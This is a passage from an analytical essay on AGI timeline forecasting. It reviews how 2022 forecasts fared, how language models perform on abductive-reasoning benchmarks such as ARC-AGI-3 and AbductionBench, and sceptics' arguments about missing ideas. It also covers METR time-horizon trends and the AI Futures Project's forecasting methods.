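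Forecasters also considered causes of delay unrelated to missing ideas, such as wars, recessions, laws against AI or a catastrophe. One team mentioned the possibility that we live in a simulation whose makers won't let us build AGI.

### An entrant who rejected the forecasts

Also in 2022, the philanthropic Future Fund offered prizes for essays that might change its views about AI. One entry focused on the ability to explain, which brought it closer to Larson's argument than anything in the tournament summary. It drew on the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch. In their view, people gain knowledge by noticing a problem, guessing at an explanation and criticising the guess, rather than by piling up observations. This process leads them to a better problem. On this view, an AGI would be a "universal explainer" that could do the same for any subject. A program like AlphaZero,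 which taught itself chess, works within rules that people gave it and can't find a problem of its own.

The essay accepts that AGI is possible, since a general-purpose computer can in principle simulate any physical process, including a brain. But it argues that programmers must first understand creativity and consciousness, citing Deutsch's rule that if you can't program something, you haven't understood it. Creativity seems to have evolved only once, which the essay takes as a sign that it won't simply appear in a large enough machine.

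He then argues that nobody can sensibly give a probability of AGI by a certain date, because to predict what people will discover, we would have to know it already, and then it wouldn't be a future discovery. That is true of a discovery's content but not of its timing. A drug company can't say which molecule will cure a disease, but it can plan using the share of past candidates that passed trials. AGI has no such record, which is why Davidson's range was so wide, but he could still make a forecast. The argument also undermines the essay's own claim that the missing knowledge is far off, since that is a prediction about when it will come.

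Deutsch's rule has less force against machine learning, which one commenter on the essay described as trial and error rather than ordinary programming. That commenter still agreed that AI would need major conceptual breakthroughs and that it was very hard to tell when or whether they would come. Another commenter estimated that about half of progress so far had come from computation, 45% from data and only 5% from new concepts. If that is right, a shortage of concepts is a smaller worry.

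### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
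|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

QuALITY tests language most directly, because a program has to follow a text of several thousand words to answer its questions. Both groups also did best on this test. The biggest surprise was the Olympiad, where the problems are new each year and a contestant has to find a proof. A proof is a form of deduction, but finding the right approach takes something very like the guessing that Peirce described.

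The forecasters also underestimated spending on AI training. The superforecasters' median estimate for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Hadshar reports in a separate comparison that Epoch AI put the figure for 2023 at about $60 million. One team had written, "Maybe the recent spending spree was just researchers showing off". Slow growth in spending was the largest single reason the superforecasters' figures gave later dates in Cotra's model, so this mistake affects their long-range views more than a missed test score does.

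These results should lower confidence in the superforecasters' dates, but not drastically. The four tests largely measure the same thing, rapid progress in language models, so the results are closer to one surprise than to four. Good scores on the tests also don't amount to AGI. Someone who expected a missing idea to matter only at the very end could have been wrong about all four tests and still be right about AGI. However, several teams had expected diminishing returns and trouble with generalisation to slow progress much earlier. *AI forecasting* separately found that an earlier group of forecasters had also underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU, with the actual results at the far edge of what they thought possible.

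Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost about $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected about $3.50. It cost $7.50, so the participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the people who did well didn't share a particular view about long-term risks. Their short-range results therefore aren't enough to decide whose AGI date to trust.

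Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, so they may not work as well for AGI. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists.

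## Since 2023: what language models achieve in abduction and language

The models known to the 2022 forecasters had learned mostly by predicting text. Since 2024, developers have added a long stage of training in which a model practises solving problems. This matters for Larson's claim that machine learning is only induction, because he was thinking of programs that extend patterns in existing data.

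### Practice as well as prediction

A model that learns only by predicting text learns to write what people would have written, including their mistakes. Reinforcement training for reasoning instead uses problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model might attempt one problem 16 times. If three attempts reach the right answer, training makes the steps in those three more probable and the steps in the other 13 less probable. This doesn't require worked solutions. After many thousands of problems, models trained this way tend to write out more steps, check their results and abandon unproductive approaches.

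A model can learn a method in this way even if the method is rare or absent in its training text, as long as it stumbles on the method at least once. So models no longer only extend patterns in what people have written. A critic can still call the process induction, since the model generalises from attempts that worked to new problems. But a mechanic learns to find faults in much the same way, so induction in that sense doesn't distinguish machines from people.

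Explanations are harder to check than sums, and Salimi and colleagues found little reinforcement training aimed at abduction. Most researchers have trained models to imitate explanations that people wrote, although a likely-sounding explanation may not be a good one. One exception is RLF-KG, which works on databases of linked facts and rewards a hypothesis for reproducing the observations. If O is the set of observed facts and A is the set that the hypothesis implies, the reward depends on their overlap:

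|O ∩ A| ÷ |O ∪ A|

A hypothesis that implies four of five observed facts, and one fact that nobody observed, scores 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. The score falls when a hypothesis leaves observed facts unexplained or predicts facts that nobody observed. The formula doesn't account for simplicity or fit with other knowledge, which are much of what makes an explanation good.

### Choosing an explanation and proposing one

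For their survey, Salimi and colleagues also ran eleven models on a set of abduction tests. The newest model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | People, on average |
|---|---|---|
| ART: choose what happened between two events | 87.2% | 91.4% |
| e-CARE: choose the likelier cause of an event | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| True Detective: solve a long mystery | 42.9% | 47.0% |
| MuSR: pick the murderer in a story | 60.8% | 92.1% |
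| DDXPlus: right disease in the top three, from a supplied list | 98.7% | Not reported |
| DDXPlus: right disease among three suggestions, with no list | 63.0% | Not reported |

The gap on True Detective could be due to chance, because the test has only 191 mysteries, though the best human solvers get more than 80% of them right. The models also had to reply with only the number of an option. This probably matters little for a two-sentence story, but it severely restricts them on a mystery with clues spread over many pages.

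A newer model has done better. In AbductionBench, a larger set of tests by Salimi and colleagues, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 73.3% on True Detective and 94.0% on ART. Each score is based on only 50 items, which is too few to show that the model beats people on ART, but its True Detective score is well above the human average.

The two diagnosis scores in the table are consistent with models being better at selecting hypotheses than at generating them. GPT-5.4 almost always ranked the right disease near the top of a supplied list, but without the list it missed the disease in more than a third of cases. Part of the drop comes from strict marking, which counted a broader or narrower name for the same illness as wrong.

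For everyday stories, the size of the gap depends on who marks the answers and how. In AbductionBench, the systems tested averaged 84.5% on ART when choosing an explanation and 38.2% when writing one. Another language model marked each written explanation by comparing it with a single reference answer. If the reference answer was that a dog ate the cake, an explanation that a hungry child ate it might fail. In the survey, a language model marked more leniently, judging only whether each explanation worked. It accepted 94% of GPT-5.4's explanations and preferred them to the human-written ones 71% of the time. In 2020, human judges had accepted fewer than half of the best model's explanations.

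Models can also explain odd outcomes, which should be harder because the most familiar explanation doesn't fit. In one item from the UNcommonsense test, someone dances terribly at a club and breaks a friend's toe, but the friends decide to keep inviting them. The language model used as a marker rated GPT-5.4's explanations above those of crowd workers in 84% of comparisons. Its ratings are a doubtful guide to quality, though, because it may favor another language model's writing style.

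Step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably help models with abduction. When a small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, wrote out its reasoning, its score for finding the missing fact in a logical argument rose from 13.3% to 68.0%. When GPT-5.6-Luna did so while proposing mechanisms in materials science, its score fell from 76.7% to 64.7%. The samples are small, but the results are a reason to doubt that training on mathematics will automatically make models better at thinking of explanations.

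### Whether abduction is the weakest of the three

Salimi and colleagues pooled results from three earlier studies that had tested models on more than one kind of inference. The median accuracy was 80% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. These results only partly fit Larson's argument that machines have deduction and induction but lack abduction. The models did much worse at abduction than at deduction, but they did even worse at induction.

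He could answer that the tests measure something else, because by induction he means a model's learning from an enormous number of examples during training, while these tests give it a few sentences and a question. One "induction" test asks how two people in a story are related. A reader who knows what a grandmother is can work out many of the answers by deduction.

The pooled figures are weak evidence for either side. The tests for each kind of inference differed in difficulty and format, so the abduction questions may just have been harder than the deduction questions. Not every model took every test, and most of the models were old, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and T5, which dates from 2019. The survey mentions one review that found abduction the easiest of the three kinds of inference for language models, and a study in which they struggled with it.

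*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) compares abduction and deduction more fairly by using the same sentences for both. It starts from an example of Peirce's in which everything that was in a bag is white and some balls are white, so perhaps the balls were in the bag. Swapping the last two statements turns this into a deduction, since if the balls were in the bag, they must be white. The researchers built 216 problems of each type, each with three possible answers.

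Without worked examples, GPT-4 solved 41.7% of the abduction problems and 72.2% of the deduction problems. With eight worked examples in the prompt, its deduction score rose to 95.8%, but its abduction score fell to 28.7%, which is worse than guessing. The gap was much smaller for the largest Llama 3 model, which scored 75.5% on abduction and 84.7% on deduction.

GPT-4 had trouble mostly with problems where neither hypothesis explained anything. In a problem of this kind, everything from a certain bakery is vegan, and these rolls came from that bakery. It follows that the rolls are vegan, but their being vegan doesn't explain why they came from there. When given no examples, GPT-4 got none of the 108 problems like this right, so it seems to have confused what follows from a fact with what would explain it. A critic of machine abduction would predict this kind of failure. But this version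 of GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is little evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Holding on to a first guess

A good reasoner also gives up an explanation when new evidence counts against it, as the woman at the window does when she sees dry roofs. Most tests can't measure this because they supply all the evidence at once. AbductionBench, a collection of 27 datasets in fields from medicine to cybersecurity, includes a few that supply it in stages. Salimi and colleagues used AbductionBench to test eight language models.

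In one task, the model must identify the group of hackers behind some malicious activity. It gets 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and names a group after each turn. It named the same group every time in 78.5% of 400 episodes, but the published scores imply that only 74 episodes began with the right group. Of the other 326, just 7 ended with the right one.

Part of what looks like a serious failure to revise may be a lack of knowledge. A model with little information about the right group won't identify it, however much evidence it gets. The later evidence may also have added less than the number of items suggests. The smallest model changed its answer in 48% of its episodes and was never right, so changing answers doesn't help a model that has no better candidates. There is also no comparison with people, who cling to first impressions too.

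In other tasks the model chooses what to find out next, for example by questioning a simulated patient. About 52% of Gemini-3.8-Flash's first questions or actions were relevant, but only 25% of its last ones were. For GPT-5.6-Luna the share fell from 37% to 18%. Part of the decline occurs because easy cases end early and only hard ones reach the later turns. The worst results came from tracing faults in cloud computing systems, where the best model found the cause in 10% of cases and half of the models never did. Picking out the relevant facts from the many in such a system is a practical version of Fodor's problem of relevance.

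Salimi and colleagues tested the models under unfavourable conditions. In the multi-turn tasks, they switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to the minimum where they couldn't switch it off. They tested none of the leading flagship models. GPT-5.6-Luna, for instance, is smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol, which Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* describes as the largest of three versions. They used only 50 items from each dataset and ran each model once on each multi-turn episode, so a score of 44% could easily be 14 points too high or too low.

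Salimi and colleagues also left out datasets that current models had saturated. That makes sense for a benchmark meant to distinguish between models, but the average score therefore doesn't represent abduction as a whole. The results are good evidence that smaller models without much reasoning tend not to revise their hypotheses. It is still an open question whether the strongest systems have the same weakness when they can reason at length.

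### Games without instructions

Most of these tests require an explanation of a familiar kind, such as a disease or a motive. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Larson once cited against language models, is meant to pose unfamiliar problems. Its first two versions show coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this static reasoning and announces a third version in which the solver must also explore, remember and discover its goals.

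That version, which the foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small games without instructions, so players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games use no language and require only basic concepts, such as that of an object. Human testers solved all of them.

The scoring rewards efficiency as well as success. If the human standard for a level is h actions and the program takes a, the score for that level is

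(h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1.

A program that takes twice as many actions as the human standard scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the standard is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. A typical person would therefore score below 100%, even after finishing every level.

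At release, no leading model scored above 1%. The best reached 0.37% in the first published results and about 0.5% in a revision the next month. The scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Score with the standard test software |
|---|---|
| Best model at release, March 2026 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% |

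A program that finished every level but used 26% more actions than the human standard would score about 63%, so Astra's score does not necessarily mean that it failed a third of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

Astra also scored 99.9% with different test software. The standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), similar changes had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the alternative software even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

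Comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is unfair, because the two models took the test under different conditions. But the alternative software is closer to how people play, since people remember their earlier reasoning between moves. Some failures that looked like an inability to form hypotheses evidently occurred because models lost hypotheses they had already formed.

A larger doubt is whether the games were still unfamiliar when the later models were tested on them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and suggests that the model may have been trained on similar puzzles. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5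 stated the hidden rules before making a move, when it had no evidence from which to infer them. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

Nobody has shown what Anthropic trained on. Practice with similar puzzles would make the scores weaker evidence about completely new kinds of problems, though it wouldn't be cheating, since people also get better at puzzles through practice.

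Whether ARC tests abduction depends on how abduction is defined. Salimi and colleagues class a small version of the original test as abduction, because the solver infers a hidden rule that explains how the grids changed. Most philosophers would call this induction, because the solver infers the rule from several examples. ARC-AGI-3 involves more of the inquiry that Peirce described. For example, a player might step on a blue tile and see a blue wall disappear. The player guesses that tiles open walls of the same colour, predicts that a red tile will open a red wall, and tries it. The guess is abduction, the prediction is deduction, and repeated testing is induction.

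Astra seems to do something like this. According to ARC Prize, it turns unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, written in its own shorthand. A critic who says that machines can't do abduction needs to explain how Astra worked out the rules without it, or argue that guessing the rules of a game is only induction. The second answer is reasonable, but it implies that the earlier low scores on the test weren't evidence of a lack of abduction.

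Each game is a small world with few objects, so it still leaves out a large part of the problem, which is searching a lifetime of memories for the relevant fact.

### Open problems in mathematics and science

Training data can't contain the answer to a question that nobody has answered. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved several old problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is about networks of points joined by lines. It states that if removing any single line would not disconnect part of the network, some collection of closed loops runs along every line exactly twice. For the edges of a cube, the loops around the six faces do this, because every edge borders two faces. Mathematicians had been looking for a general proof since the 1970s.

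This is OpenAI's claim about its own model, so it deserves less weight than the ARC scores, which an outside organisation measured. If the proof is correct, the model did more than repeat an argument that somebody had written down. But mathematics is an unusually favourable subject. Someone else had already stated the problem precisely, and a program or an expert can check each step of a proof.

Answers in science can seldom be checked so clearly. Some AbductionBench tasks require a model to propose a research hypothesis, which the marker compares with a reference answer. GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded 78.7% of the time on hypotheses in computer science. However, these hypotheses came from existing papers, and a model may have already encountered the paper or later work that assumed its conclusion.

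A real discovery would be better evidence of hypothesis generation, but it can be hard to tell who had the idea. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If those findings contained the main hypothesis, Claude may only have helped develop or test it. If they contained only puzzling observations, Claude may have supplied the explanation. Settling this would take a full record of what the researchers told the model and when, and without one the case is weak evidence that Claude generated the hypothesis.

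### Conversation and murder stories

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reports a controlled version of Turing's game with five-minute conversations. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used slang, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time. The judges correctly identified the machine 27% of the time, well below the 70% maximum that Turing had predicted.

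Without the instruction to play a character, GPT-4.5 did much worse, though its knowledge of English was the same. Judges took it for the human only 36% of the time. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns a user's remarks into questions, passed for the human 23% of the time. The game therefore measures whether a program sounds like a stranger chatting online at least as much as whether it understands. Judges also have little chance in five minutes of small talk to find the unfamiliar cases where Bender and Koller expected a text-trained model to fail.

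Longer texts provide better evidence of models' failure than the two-sentence stories, on which people are no longer far ahead. In a murder story from MuSR, the reader has to combine scattered clues with everyday knowledge to decide which suspect did it. People get 92.1% right, but none of the eleven models in the survey by Salimi and colleagues got more than 68%. GPT-5.4 got 60.8%, which was worse than the older GPT-4o.

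But the models in this test had to answer without writing any reasoning, whereas a person who reads a murder story can stop, go back and check a suspect's alibi. The result suggests that GPT-5.4 doesn't pick up everything a story implies as it reads, which is a difference from people. It doesn't show that the model would fail if it could work through the clues, as it can in ordinary use.

The length of the text matters for other systems too. AbductionBench includes Jev, a commercial system that chooses among supplied options without writing any text. Jev scored 86.7% on the short ART stories but 36.0% on True Detective, less than half of Gemini-3.8-Flash's score. A system can evidently score well on very short stories without doing much of what a reader of a detective novel has to do.

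### Looking inside the models

Test scores can't show whether a model considered an explanation or just produced familiar words, and its written reasoning doesn't settle this either. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which did not match what it had done.

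Another of their cases is close to abduction. They described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and other symptoms, and asked which further symptom a doctor should ask about. The model answered "visual disturbances". They found activity inside the network corresponding to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, although neither the question nor the answer named it. When they suppressed this activity, the model suggested a symptom that fitted a different illness. So the model had apparently formed a diagnosis and used it to decide what to ask.

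This is stronger evidence than a correct answer alone, because the researchers changed the suspected hypothesis and the answer changed with it. But the symptoms were a textbook combination, which the model could have recognised from medical writing. Lindsey and colleagues also said the method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Similar work is relevant to Bender and Koller's argument that a system trained only on form has no access to what the form is about. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network was never shown a board, but the researchers could work out the position of the discs from its internal numbers. When they altered those numbers to represent a different position, its predicted moves changed to match. The network had built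 a usable model of the board from text-like sequences. However, a list of Othello moves determines the board completely, whereas no amount of writing about bears fully determines what a bear is like.

Research on how models carry out abduction internally had not got much further by early 2026. Salimi and colleagues found that nobody had established which parts of a model generate hypotheses, which parts evaluate them, or how a model represents several rival explanations at once. Answers would help with forecasting, because a model that considers rival explanations and rejects those the evidence contradicts is more likely to cope with cases unlike its training data than one that has memorised which answers go with which clues. Searle would not accept that weighing explanations in this way amounts to understanding.

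## Since 2023: how forecasters treat the obstacles that remain

Sceptics now seldom argue that AGI is distant because nobody can program abduction. They usually name several things that people do well and AI systems do badly, and expect each to need basic research. A typical list has six entries:

- *Hierarchical planning* means dividing a task into smaller tasks and dividing those again. Moving house includes packing the kitchen, which includes finding something to wrap the glasses in.
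- *Continual learning* means learning on the job. Developers normally fix a model's settings when training ends, so the model keeps nothing from a conversation except what it writes down.
- *Learning from video* is difficult because film has no convenient unit like the word. A model can give a probability to each possible next word, but not to each possible arrangement of pixels in the next frame.
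- *Data efficiency* means learning from few examples. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program for the video game StarCraft II, began by imitating 971,000 games between people. At ten minutes a game, that is more than 18 years of play without a break.
- *Generalization* means coping with cases unlike those in the training data.
- *Reliability* matters most in long jobs. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets 99% of steps right will finish 37% of its jobs, and one that gets 99.9% right will finish 90%.

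Generalization, which also worried teams in the 2022 tournament, is close to Larson's complaint about novelty. Continual learning overlaps with the worry about abduction, since a reasoner who forgets how a test came out can't use the result to revise a hypothesis. But even a machine that was excellent at explaining things would still face the other obstacles. For example, a brilliant diagnostician who made a serious error in every tenth case would be too unreliable to employ.

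Understanding ordinary language is no longer listed among the obstacles. Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He mainly objects that text teaches a machine too little about the physical world, and he wants systems that learn from video to predict what will happen next. The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks can't be trusted outside their training data. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, though someone who expects AGI in 2028 could agree with him about that.

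AGI within a few years looks unlikely with six problems still unsolved, unless AGI doesn't require solving all of them or one solution would work for several. A method that let models learn from a few examples while in use might solve two or three at once.

### Benson-Tilsen's missing ideas

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, has a more unified objection that is closer to Larson's. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with another researcher, Abram Demski, he distinguishes copying an idea from getting it "originarily", which means being the source of one's own grasp of it. A child works out what chairs are largely by dealing with them, and later attaches the word. Benson-Tilsen says a language model doesn't do this.

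This is hypothesis generation, defined more usefully. An idea can be originary even if other people had it first, so every child meets the standard. This makes it more plausible that general intelligence requires the ability.

His argument about dates runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms.
2. Computers don't contain these ideas by default, just as piles of steel aren't bridges by default.
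3. There is no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of the ideas.
4. So forecasters know little about when AGI will arrive, and should spread their probabilities over many years.

The conclusion is that nobody should be confident of an early date, a weaker claim than that the date is late. Demski had put about 60% on AGI within five years. Benson-Tilsen gave the leading companies' current work less than a 4% chance of producing it by 2030, but said he would have found 15% much less strange than 60%. In an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he put his median at around 2075 and stressed that the figure was rough. He defines AGI as a system that discovers how to make discoveries and uses them to change the world as much as humanity has. He suggested modelling the date with Erlang distributions, which describe how long it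 takes for several events to happen one after another.

Demski agrees that models do badly on novel tasks and need far more data than people, but he doubts that these limits are fundamental. Developers changed their methods twice in a few years, first by training models on people's ratings of their answers and then by having them practise on checkable problems. He thinks each change raised the limit on what models could do. He also cites the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person learns from. Some of these models reached GPT-2's level. Benson-Tilsen answers, reasonably, that GPT-2 was much worse than the models under discussion.

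Another participant compared the debate to whack-a-mole, because each time someone suggests a way round one obstacle, another appears. On this view, a forecaster should expect obstacles that nobody has named yet. Demski replied that researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail as often as they like and try again. He added that models may not need to be creative to speed up this work, because people will have more time to think if models take over the laborious parts of research.

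Benson-Tilsen doubts that more free time would help much, because most people never have an idea of the required kind, while a genius may have several. This explanation fits relativity better than it fits the two changes of method Demski mentions, which company teams produced within a few years of each other. If Benson-Tilsen replies that those weren't the important ideas, he needs some way to recognise an important one before AGI arrives.

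Part of his evidence is also out of date. He pointed to models' poor performance on truly novel tasks, but models have since produced new results in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, a November 2026 issue of his newsletter on AI, reports that the model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was originally 17.4 million lines long, in a language that lets a computer check each step. A newsletter item is weak evidence for such a large claim. Mathematicians would also need to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture and find out who supplied which ideas. If the proof holds up and Claude supplied some of the main ideas, the objection about novelty will have to be much narrower.

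### What AI researchers say about present methods

Many AI researchers also suspect that current approaches are missing something. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for its 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research and received 475 responses, about two thirds of them from universities. Of the respondents, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

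The question was about whether AGI needs a breakthrough and didn't mention how soon one might come, although people often cite the answers as evidence that AGI is far off. "Current approaches" is also vague. Models trained to reason were only months old at the time, so some respondents may have counted them as current while others saw them as a new approach. The people who chose to answer may also not be typical of the field.

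In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, telling them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A year earlier, the forecast date had been 2060. Some respondents were instead asked when machines could take over every occupation, and the corresponding date was 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the wording alone seems to have moved the date by almost seventy years.

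The AAAI surveyed different people, but the two results are compatible. A researcher can doubt that larger versions of today's systems will be enough and still expect someone to find a better method within 25 years.

### How an obstacle would show up in a trend

Other forecasters try to avoid judging what is missing. They measure how fast models are improving and extend the trend, so an obstacle affects their date only if it slows the measured progress. The most widely used measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it works like this:

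1. Professionals attempt tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. A model makes six attempts at each task.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs.

The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the model can do, and not how long the model can work. If t is the human time, h the 50% horizon and b a number for how steeply success declines, the curve is

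P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ].

If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one. The curve also shows why reliability is a separate concern. With the same b, a model with a 16-hour horizon reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

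Tasks can be hard for reasons other than length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between one and a half and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So some tasks of ordinary length require something the model can't do, and the average success rate across all tasks can rise for years while models still can't do it.

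METR (2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days using its earlier set of tasks. The new tasks raised the estimated horizon for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Changing the tasks therefore altered the trend by about as much as a moderate obstacle might.

If long projects require learning on the job, models that can't learn this way should stall as tasks get longer. METR had seen no sign of this by mid-2026, which suggests that none of the six obstacles matters much for self-contained software tasks of up to several hours. This finding is weaker evidence about projects that take months.

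A slowdown would also be ambiguous, because a graph of time horizons would look much the same whether spending on training was growing more slowly or an idea was missing. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because developers could increase spending on reinforcement training very quickly only while it was a small part of their budgets.

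### Where the measure runs out

In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model can do nearly all the tasks, it fails too few of them to show the task length at which its success rate would fall to half.

The scale has a problem at the lower end as well. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take people thirty minutes. Models could therefore extend their horizon from three minutes to thirty much more easily than from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time much as METR assumed, so the criticism applies mainly to older models.

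METR updated its tests on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of their post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an account in MIT Technology Review, says that the update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

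Of these tasks, designing a useful test is the closest to hypothesis generation, because the designer has to think of something worth finding out. Failure at this task is therefore the best recent support for the older worry. That support would be stronger with a human comparison, since METR's staff might also reject most designs by people given the same instructions and time.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the benchmark trend exaggerates what AI does in real work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's models completed at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than it would have on METR's trend. Naam attributes this to the messiness of real work, which automatically graded tests leave out. METR agrees that its tasks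 are cleaner than most jobs and that models do worse on messy tasks. The data partly reflect staff habits, since staff choose which tasks to give the models, but they would probably hand over longer tasks as the models improved.

### From a trend to a date

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, uses such measurements to forecast when AI will reach certain milestones. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. One of the group's milestones is the Automated Coder, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work.

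In a simplified version of the calculation, a model has an 80% horizon of two hours and an Automated Coder needs one of a working year, or about 2,000 hours. That thousandfold increase is ten doublings, which would take 40 months at four months each or 55 months at five and a half. A sceptic could account for an obstacle by specifying when the doublings will slow. If the last five each took eight months instead of four, the total would be 60 months.

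In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid 2030.

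In August the AI Futures Project acknowledged that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. The group therefore added two other methods, one based on company revenue and the other on uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 that August, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. If the true uplift was only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, it takes almost nine doublings, or 44 months.

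All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the same few people chose the inputs, and they admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

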